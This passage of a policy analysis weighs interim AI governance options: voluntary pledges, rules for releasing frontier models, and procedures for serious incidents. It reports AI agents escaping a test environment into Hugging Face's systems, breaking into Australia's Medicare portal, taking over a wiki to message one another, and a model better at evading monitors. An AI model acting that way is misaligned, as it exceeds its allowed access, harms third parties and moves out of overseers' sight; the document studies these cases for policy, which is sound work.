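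American chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster had damaged their reputation. Members who ignored it faced no real sanction. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members and found that members improved more slowly. They attribute this to dirtier companies joining for the good name and then doing little. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, all closely watched, so it is harder for poor performers to hide among better ones than it was in a chemical association with well over a hundred members.

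### Hassabis's case for starting voluntarily

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to which developers would submit their models, voluntarily at first and later as a requirement.

This order has several advantages. A voluntary arrangement can start quickly. The agencies designed the August framework in 60 days, whereas a regulator that writes its own safety rules usually needs 17 months or more. A voluntary arrangement also lets testers learn what a review involves before a legislature fixes the details. If a proper test for biological risks takes six weeks, it is better to find that out before Congress sets a 30-day limit by statute. Companies may also share more when the results cannot lead to a fine.

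The plan's weak point is that it leaves mandatory membership for later. Hassabis modelled it on FINRA, the brokers' overseer. Congress authorised FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, in 1938 but did not require all brokers who traded with the public outside the exchanges to join until 1983. The association worked reasonably well in the meantime because staying out was expensive. Members could refuse to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a broker who left lost money on every trade with a member. Hassabis's plan would need a similar incentive to join, but AI developers don't depend on discounts from one another.

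European carmakers went from voluntary to mandatory limits much faster. In 1998 they promised the European Commission that the average new car would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, and the Commission said it would propose a law if they failed. They met an interim target for 2003 but missed the final one, as new cars in the EU still averaged about 154 grams in 2008. In 2009 the EU adopted a binding limit of 130 grams, with fines, and the average fell to about 127 by 2013, two years before the limit applied in full. The comparison somewhat overstates the law's effect, because fuel prices and the recession also pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and laboratory tests increasingly understated emissions on the road.

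The carmakers' promise had a numerical target, a deadline and an official measurement that everyone accepted, so its failure was obvious. The accord has no comparable standard for judging whether a company has failed. If a company's controls miss a dangerous ability in 2027, the company can argue that it kept its promise because it had controls, a team, an auditor and a committee.

### Whether a pledge weakens the pressure for a law

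A voluntary agreement can also make the later law less likely. If a pledge seems to be working, legislators have less reason to spend effort on a difficult bill, and companies can point to the pledge when they oppose one.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials, some of whom were told that companies had adopted modest voluntary measures. In all three groups, the people who were told this were less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments relied on survey answers about pollution, and real legislators respond to more than one piece of information, but the mechanism could easily apply to AI.

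Some reactions to the accord fit this pattern. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu (2026) interprets in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as treating the job as done. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start". Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will keep to self-regulation for now.

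Other evidence suggests the opposite. The 2023 commitments did not stop California, New York and Illinois from passing laws, and those laws require much of what the leading developers had already promised. A pledge can make a law easier to pass, because companies can hardly call a requirement impossible when they claim to meet it already. The accord itself states that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. In September, a month after the companies had accepted the framework, Senate negotiators were still discussing a power to block unsafe models.

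A voluntary pledge seems most likely to take the place of a law when it has no end date, because legislators can then postpone the law indefinitely without deciding against it. The risk is also greater when the pledge is vague, because opponents of regulation can keep calling it a success.

### What would make the bridge hold

A voluntary agreement is much more likely to last until a regulator is ready if it has published terms, a named monitor, an expiry date and a consequence for leaving. The American arrangements have few of these.

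| | Testing agreements | Order and August framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published terms | Summary only | Order published; framework still secret in mid-October | Yes, but general |
| Named monitor | None; CAISSI tests models but does not police the agreements | None; several agencies share the review | Auditors that the companies hire, and a White House working group |
| Expiry date | None announced | None announced | None announced |
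| Consequence for leaving | None announced | None formally; possible loss of contracts and early access | None formally |

The government could easily publish the terms of the agreements, and doing so would answer many of the complaints about the framework. The monitor should be able to say publicly that a company has broken its promise, which nobody could do in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists suggests could take this role, as could CAISSI if it published its findings. A developer should not be able to choose or dismiss the monitor.

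If a voluntary agreement has a fixed expiry date, companies and officials have to renew it in public or explain why they haven't. The agreement might lapse before the law arrives, and developers that wanted to get out could simply wait. But little protection would be lost, because developers can already leave a voluntary agreement at any time. A one-year term is probably about right, given how much models change in that time.

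The consequence for leaving is the hardest part to get right. If it is too mild, the least careful developer leaves, and the others have to compete with a company that skips the thirty days. If it is too severe, the agreement works as a licence, but without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide, and Thierer's complaint would then be fair. A government can avoid both problems by buying AI only from companies that keep to the agreement, and by giving a company written notice and a chance to reply before it stops buying. Losing those sales would matter less to a developer that sells little to the government, and not at all to a foreign one that publishes its weights for free.

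Such an agreement could help in the invented country, where the president signs the Frontier AI Act on 1 March 2027 but developers have no duty to report incidents until 1 September. Suppose that on the day the Act is signed, the main developers also sign a pledge to report serious incidents to the telecoms regulator within 72 hours. The regulator may publish the name of any company that fails to. The pledge's terms become part of every government AI contract, and it runs until 1 March 2028, when the new agency gets its power to fine. When the model breaks into the hospital's network in July 2027, the regulator has a good chance of hearing about it within three days. If the developer doesn't report the break-in and the hospital finds out anyway, the government can cancel a contract, but it still cannot order the developer to switch the model off.

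## Deciding which frontier capabilities may be released meanwhile

A regulator that cannot order a developer to switch off a model has good reason to care about the decision to release it. Developers still make that decision almost entirely on their own. A legislature that wants a release rule before its new oversight body is ready can choose from seven, listed here from lightest to strictest.

| Rule | What the half-built body must be able to do | Main cost | How it fails |
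|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | Nothing | The public bears the whole risk | Officials learn of a dangerous ability from the news |
| Notice | Receive a report and read it | Paperwork | The report is vague, or nobody acts on it |
| Review with default-release | Test each model by a deadline | A short, predictable delay | The testers run late and the model ships anyway |
| Review with default-hold | Test every model, and defend a refusal in court | A delay with no certain end | A staff shortage stops safe models too |
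| Staged access | Check who gets the model early, and decide when to widen the group | Most people wait, while the chosen few gain an advantage | Someone in the group leaks access, or the group never widens |
| Ceiling on named capabilities | Define each capability and have a reliable test for it | Useful work close to the limit | The danger comes from an ability that nobody named |
| Full standstill | Find out whether anyone is training or releasing models in secret | Everything the new models would have done | Work continues in private or abroad, and nobody agrees on when to stop waiting |

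California already requires a form of notice by making large developers publish a report with each new model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would do much the same nationally. According to the summary from the Office of Representative Lori Trahan (2026), developers would publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks before or when they deploy it. A report published on release day leaves officials no time to respond before the release, so a notice rule would be much more useful if it required even two weeks between the two.

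A stricter rule does not always need a more capable body. A standstill needs hardly any testers, because nobody has to judge individual models. Default-hold is probably the hardest rule for a new body to run, because the body has to finish every review, including those of harmless models.

### What happens when the deadline passes

Under default-release, the public bears the risk of a slow test. Under default-hold, the developer and its customers pay for the delay.

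OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making release the default. The most capable models would have to go through an evaluation by CAISI (now CAISSI) before their public release. CAISI would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

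In a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a gate can constrain releases only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. This is a serious problem for a new body. In the earlier example with 20 testers, 28 of 30 reviews finished late. OpenAI partly anticipates the objection by starting compulsory evaluations only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, but its plan therefore includes no compulsory testing before then.

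Several bills in Congress would start sooner. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights and runtime details at least 21 days before release. Developers that refuse would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stays available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill text from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, rather than by the computing power used to train it. This definition would include a small but dangerous model, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the law covers it.

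The law firm King & Spalding notes that Warner's bill does not make release conditional on completed tests or address tests that take longer than 21 days. In practice this probably means release by default, because a developer that has handed everything over has met the bill's requirements.

Warner and Senator Brian Schatz also proposed a bill to give the government 45 days' access, but it failed in the Senate on 29 September 2026, the day six developers signed the White House accord. Forty-five days would be enough for one four-week review, but not if the model first had to wait for another review to finish.

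An older bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to default-hold. Its text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Energy Department test the most powerful systems and would bar developers from deploying them, even as open source, unless they comply with the testing programme. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025), the department would have 90 days to set the programme up, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. OSHA needed longer than 90 days even with a stock of borrowed rules. If the ban on deployment began before the programme could accept a model, Congress would have unintentionally halted the release of these systems.

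In a June essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and called for compulsory technical tests like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. The framework that Anthropic published with the essay would let the government block risky models, as The Decoder reports, and would set up a system for assigning evaluators so that companies can't pick the most lenient one.

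The Senate bill that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating includes a similar power. As Stan describes the draft, a company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court, and developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

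A power to block a model's release differs from a rule that holds the model by default. If officials must show that a model is unsafe before they can stop it, the model ships when testing is unfinished because they don't yet have the evidence. Drafters who want the blocking power to work before the new body is ready therefore have to specify who carries the burden of proof when the evidence is incomplete.

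The default also changes how people behave before the deadline. Under default-release, a developer gains by answering the testers' questions slowly, unless the law pauses the deadline until the answers arrive. Under default-hold, the testers have less reason to hurry, because people will blame them more readily for a disaster than for a delay. But default-hold also gives the industry a reason to want a well-staffed regulator, as it gave English builders, whereas developers under default-release lose nothing if the testing body stays small.

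### Mythos Preview's first fifty users

So far, companies have done most of the experimenting with staged access. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, so it offered the model to a small group called Project Glasswing. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

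| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to Glasswing partners, roughly 50 at first |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the project to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public gets Claude Fable 5, while a few Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | US export controls lead Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
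| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens a programme with three levels of access for security professionals |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. They had a nine-week head start before a model of this class reached the public. That is a gain for defence, although somebody still has to write a patch for each flaw and get users to install it.

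Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the public version has additional classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything harmful. A developer can therefore hold back one capability while releasing the rest of the model, as long as the classifiers work.

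Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls barring foreigners from using it. It did so after Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The controls shut out everybody because Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts routine programming more often. By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but nobody in government seems to have published a different one.

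The models stayed off the market until officials were satisfied, as under default-hold, but there were no published criteria, no deadline and no right of appeal. Tech Policy Press called export controls a blunt tool. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), five Democratic senators asked which officials make such decisions and how a company can submit evidence to contest them. They also said that OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 in June after discussions with the administration.

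Staged access suits an oversight body that is still being set up, because checking the early users takes far less skill than testing the model. The body could publish the criteria for early access, keep a list of who has it, and set a date by which access must widen unless someone gives a reason for delay. Without such rules, the developer gives early access to the customers it favours. Large technology companies and banks then repair their systems first, and a small hospital may still be exposed when the model is released to the public.

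### How OpenAI released a model it rated Critical

Under OpenAI's internal safety rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, a model gets a Critical cyber rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

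OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. In one test, experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found a less dramatic improvement. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges of the hardest type, which involve real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra never broke into a fully hardened target.

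The biology results were different. OpenAI used four prediction tasks to test for Critical abilities, which would help an expert create a new pathogen. The table gives the best score from any version of Astra, including one trained not to refuse.

| What the model had to predict | Best score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
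| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How bacterial viruses and plasmids evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra did not reach any of the thresholds, but they are weak evidence of where danger begins. OpenAI calls them preliminary and set them partly by asking outside experts. On another test, which involves finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48 percent, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36 percent. OpenAI therefore kept its safeguards for the lower rating, High, which covers helping a novice make a known pathogen.

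An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Both relied on a confidential report, which the system card summarises for the public. The public version of Astra refuses most offensive cyber work, but vetted defenders can use it for more of that work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration exploit under normal safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue.

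Although no law required it, OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release, brought in outside testers, and admitted that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in tests designed to provoke this. Four private teams failed to find a way around the safeguards that was serious enough to meet the testing criteria. But OpenAI's own automated search found new ways around them, which the company then had to fix. One of its programming interfaces also lacks the system that monitors the model itself for harmful actions.

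The more basic weakness is that the same company wrote the thresholds, judged the results and earned money from the release. An independent body might well have made the same decision, but it would have needed the confidential report and probably more than the two days between the final rating and the launch.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 to 1976

Biologists once stopped a few kinds of experiment while there was no regulator to judge them. By 1973 they could join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, and some feared creating microbes that spread cancer or resisted treatment. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. A committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University replied in a letter to *Science* in July 1974. Its eleven signatories, several of whom worked on the technique themselves, asked colleagues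 everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where this did not already occur in nature;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a cell.

The committee asked only for caution with a third kind of experiment, putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. It had no legal power, but researchers appear to have complied.

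The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with provisional rules. Riskier experiments needed stronger physical containment, such as sealed laboratories, and stronger biological containment, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these rules into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

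The guidelines came 23 months after the letter, a gap about as long as the AI Office's. Most genetic research continued throughout because the signatories had restricted only named experiments. They also replaced those restrictions in steps, without waiting for complete rules.

Such a ceiling is harder to keep for AI. A biologist in 1974 knew before starting whether an experiment would put a virus gene into a bacterium, but AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. NIH could withdraw a laboratory's grant, whereas investors and customers pay for frontier models. Commercial pressure was also weak in 1974, and compliance slipped once it grew. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing others to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. NIH's guidelines never formally bound private companies.

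A ceiling would be easier to enforce in AI. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, and their data centres are hard to hide, whereas hundreds of laboratories could do the forbidden experiments with ordinary equipment. A ceiling agreed by five or six developers would cover nearly all the work that matters, at least until others caught up.

The drafters of an AI ceiling would have to decide whether it applies to a model with or without its safeguards. A ban on Critical cyber abilities would cover Astra if testers measured the model without safeguards, but might not if they measured what an ordinary customer can get it to do. Testing without safeguards is safer, since thieves and insiders may get around them. But it would also have kept defenders from using Astra, and it would give developers less reason to improve safeguards.

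### Copied weights and models kept inside

For open-weight models, it only makes sense to measure capabilities without safeguards. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, and can often cheaply train away its refusals. The developer cannot suspend access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or fix weaknesses found later in copies people have already downloaded. An order to withdraw the model would remove the official download but not those copies.

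Default-release is therefore a poor rule for weights, because one missed deadline can lead to a release that cannot be reversed. A fair compromise would let the developer offer the model through its own servers at the deadline but publish the weights only after testers had finished, perhaps with several months of ordinary use in between. This would delay independent researchers, who rely on open weights to study models closely, and small companies that need to avoid depending on a large one. It also would not cover weights that a foreign developer posts online.

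Release rules also don't cover models that never leave the company, as in the Hugging Face breach, and a strict rule could increase the internal risk. If a model has to wait three months for approval, its developer can use it for research in the meantime, when far fewer outsiders are able to notice a problem. OpenAI partly addressed this risk with Astra by requiring the model to pass an alignment evaluation and a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. Under OpenAI's proposal for federal law, certified outside organisations would periodically assess highly capable internal models.

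In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes directly limiting how developers use their own models internally. Once a developer had a much stronger model, it would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting that model help build the next one. Customers might get the model before the company's own researchers could use it to develop its successor, although news reports could easily mistake the wait for a delay before public release. The government could also block risky training, and evaluators would work inside the laboratories.

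This would be difficult for a new body, because someone has to decide when a model counts as "much stronger" and evaluators have to be able to see what staff use it for. A simpler version could start sooner. Developers would tell the body within a few days when an internal model passes one of their own danger thresholds, and would describe the controls. OpenAI's public announcement in August contained most of that information, so such a duty is practical.

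### One model under all seven rules

Suppose a developer is ready to release a model called Linden and sends it to a new agency, which has 45 days to review it. The cyber tests end on day 20 and show that Linden, without safeguards, can break into well-defended company networks on its own. The biology tests involve volunteers in a real laboratory and take 75 days, so at the deadline all the agency knows about Linden's biology capabilities is that it answers questions about laboratory work better than most experts.

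| Rule | When the public gets Linden | Use of the cyber result | Use of the biology result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | Day 0 | 20 days late | 75 days late |
| Two weeks' notice | Day 14 | 6 days late | 61 days late |
| Default-release | Day 45 | 25 days to press for better safeguards | 30 days late |
| Default-hold | Day 75 at the earliest | The agency can insist on better safeguards | In time |
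| Staged access, with 90 days for defenders | Day 110 | Vetted defenders start on day 20 | In time |
| Ceiling on both abilities | When both tests put the model below the limits | Over the limit if measured without safeguards | Nobody can apply the limit before day 75 |
| Full standstill | When the standstill ends | None | None |

Under staged access the defenders would have to use Linden with its biology help blocked, since those tests are still running when they start.

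The choice between default-release and default-hold concerns the thirty days from day 45 to day 75. Suppose having Linden on the market, rather than only the older models, is worth $20 million a day to its users and developer. Holding it for thirty days then costs $600 million. Let *p* be the probability that a release in those thirty days would cause a disaster that the hold would have prevented, and *H* the damage in dollars. Holding is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is more than $600 million.

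If a disaster would cost $1 billion (the amount in New York's definition of catastrophic risk), *p* would have to be above 60 percent to justify waiting, so the agency should let Linden go ahead. The break-even point falls to 0.6 percent for damage of $100 billion and to 0.06 percent, or about one in 1,700, for a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. Nobody can estimate *p* well enough to treat these figures as an answer, and the daily value is invented. But the calculation shows why one default for every capability is a mistake. Waiting for an unfinished test is justified when a capability could start a pandemic, even if the danger is very unlikely, but may not be when the possible damage is more limited.

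A law could therefore make a hold the default for biological abilities and open weights, and limit a model with unfinished cyber tests to staged access instead of general release. The hold should end after one extension of, say, thirty days unless the interim authority signs an order giving reasons that a court can review. Otherwise, a shortage of biologists to run the tests could keep Linden off the market for a year.

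The developer might ask to release Linden on day 45 with all risky biology blocked. That would preserve most of the benefit, but it relies on safeguards that sometimes fail. When the research organisation SecureBio tested the safeguarded version of Astra, the model refused 83 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, so about one in six got through. Not all of those answers would help someone make a weapon, but this is still weak protection against a capability that testers have not yet measured.

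### Lost benefits and foreign competitors

Any restriction on release prevents some useful work. A model that finds 10,000 serious flaws for fifty organisations could presumably find many more for everybody else. Overcautious safeguards also block useful work. According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused to help with so much of the work.

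While a release is delayed, users can still use older models and miss only what the new one adds. For writing and most office tasks, a month's wait does little damage. Delay is harder to justify for cyber defence, because defenders may need the new model's added capabilities. Staged access addresses this problem better than a shorter review would, provided that hospitals, water companies and the volunteers who maintain free software can join. They may also need someone to pay for their use of the model.

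Opponents of holds also warn that customers will turn to China. The senators, who want more oversight, report that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the Fable 5 order. Share prices move for many reasons, but a foreign company that lost its main AI model overnight would be sensible to look for another supplier. The senators object mostly to the unpredictability. A published 45-day review would let customers plan ahead, which they could not do in June.

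A fixed review also reduces a country's lead less than it seems to. The developer can train its next model while the testers examine the current one, so each release comes 45 days later but the interval between releases stays the same. The lead in products on the market therefore shrinks by 45 days only once. Developers do lose revenue and the chance to learn from public use during each review. Amodei's wait, by contrast, could slow the research itself each time a much stronger model appears, and a foreign rival that did not wait would gain a little each time. That is a good argument for seeking a similar promise from other countries, but a weak one for having no wait at all while American developers are ahead.

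Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities that had led Washington to restrict Fable 5. Keeping a capability off the American market does little good if attackers can already get it elsewhere, so testers should run the best freely available model through the same tests before they recommend a hold.

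## Handling a serious incident before anyone has full powers

Reviewing a model before release does little good if the damage happens while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had got into a web portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. At the time, no AI regulator in Europe or Australia could make OpenAI answer questions about either incident.

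### Hugging Face

The dates up to 21 July come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI later published.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd activity from a cyber test, and OpenAI's staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that its agents have taken control of an internal service, shuts the service down, and resumes testing |
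| 11–13 July | The models enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 14 October | The Commission discloses that it has sent OpenAI formal questions |

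Hugging Face, the victim, therefore knew of the break-in before OpenAI, whose models had caused it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had already gone to the local police by then. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* adds that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

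It is less clear whether the duty covered this breach. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research prototype it never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, was also involved. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the prototype alone had been involved, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

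The definition of a serious incident is another difficulty. According to DLA Piper (2025), the incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI's agents copied private code from Hugging Face, which could count only as harm to property, and even that is a poor fit. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed, is more useful here because it sets a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

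### Whether Brussels learned from a blog post

Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the breach from a company blog post conflicts with the Commission's account. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* says a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. Bastians and Herbosch also write that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office.

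Both accounts may be partly right. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and published its statement on 21 July, so it can hardly have given Brussels more than a day's notice. Article 55 does not require anyone to tell the European Parliament, and Benifei may well have read the news on OpenAI's website. The complaint seems fair for almost everyone in the EU except the AI Office. An earlier warning would have changed little, because in July the office could only ask questions and had no power to compel answers.

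OpenAI's later reporting followed no obvious rule. In the spring, its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to leave one another about 18,000 posts, with no measurable damage. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI on this incident but would not say when, so it is impossible to judge whether the delay was undue. In May, other OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had filed no formal report on that attack, and that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it.

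No authority ordered a fix after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the prototype, restricted researchers' access to it, and tightened controls on its test systems. From 2 August the Commission could have ordered measures, but Cornelißen notes that it normally has to hold a structured dialogue with the developer first. Its strongest orders, to withdraw or recall a model, would also have achieved nothing because the prototype was never on the market.

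### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline of the Medicare case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. The AI Incident Database gives the date as 18 June, presumably because of the time difference. According to the database, the agent is not known to have seen anyone's personal Medicare information.

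| Stage | Ended on | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach and documents it | 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of old test and training runs. It waited four weeks, then sent an email at 2.42 am to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* invites people to use this channel to report weaknesses or errors they come across, but expressly does not permit them to test its systems. Nobody read the email until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Technicians took until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real. Australia's cyber coordinator and its AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only after nine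 days.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice about the Hugging Face breach on 24 July. At the time, it did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

OpenAI seems to have had no clear legal duty to tell anyone in Australia about the breach. Australia had no law on AI incidents, and its data-breach law puts the duty to notify on the organisation that holds personal information, not on whoever breaks in. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a proposal to make outside companies quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers. This proposal would not have helped, because OpenAI was the source of the breach and no identifiers are known to have leaked.

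Services Australia repaired its own portal, and political pressure produced the rest of the response. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman directly (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). In October an OpenAI executive apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal controls (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The government now plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. A country with less influence over OpenAI, or one whose breach attracted less publicity, might have received only the email.

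### What older laws can do

Computer crime law is the most obvious fallback, and it gives police strong tools, including search warrants. Most countries with advanced technology companies have also joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Its members must let their authorities order someone to preserve computer data quickly, for up to 90 days at a time. But the crime of breaking into a computer normally requires intent. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, and courts do not treat a model as a person capable of intent. Police can investigate freely while they suspect an ordinary hacker, but a warrant may become harder to justify once they learn that a model acted without instructions. The law firm Sparke Helmore, which examines how Australian criminal and privacy law might apply, calls such intrusions a new and evolving category of risk.

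Data protection authorities can act quickly. In March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. In the EU, an organisation must report a breach of personal data within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. These powers are useful only when personal data is involved, and the Medicare breach apparently did not involve any.

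Rules on critical infrastructure have short deadlines too. Under the EU's main cybersecurity directive, a large power company or hospital must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Australia's law goes further by letting a minister authorise binding directions for up to 20 days during a serious cyberattack. Both laws are aimed at the organisations that run the infrastructure, so an official could tell a hospital to disconnect its computers but would have more trouble telling a developer in San Francisco to stop the model that was attacking the hospital.

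The remaining options are general emergency powers and powers written for other purposes, such as the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market in June. These powers can stop a model within hours, but they tend to have vague criteria and few safeguards for the company, so they are a poor choice for anything less than a real emergency.

### A minimum interim procedure

In both cases, older laws leave two gaps. A developer may not have to report what its model did to someone else, and usually nobody can order the developer to stop. A short interim law could fill these gaps long before the permanent body is ready.

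1. The government names one contact point, with staff on duty day and night, and publishes its address. The contact point passes each report on the same day to the cyber agency, the police, the data protection authority and the future AI body.
2. A developer reports within 72 hours of having good reason to think that a model has entered someone else's system without permission or got past the controls meant to contain it. If the activity is still going on, it has 24 hours. The first report can be incomplete.
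3. From that moment the developer keeps all logs, internal messages about the incident and the exact version of the model.
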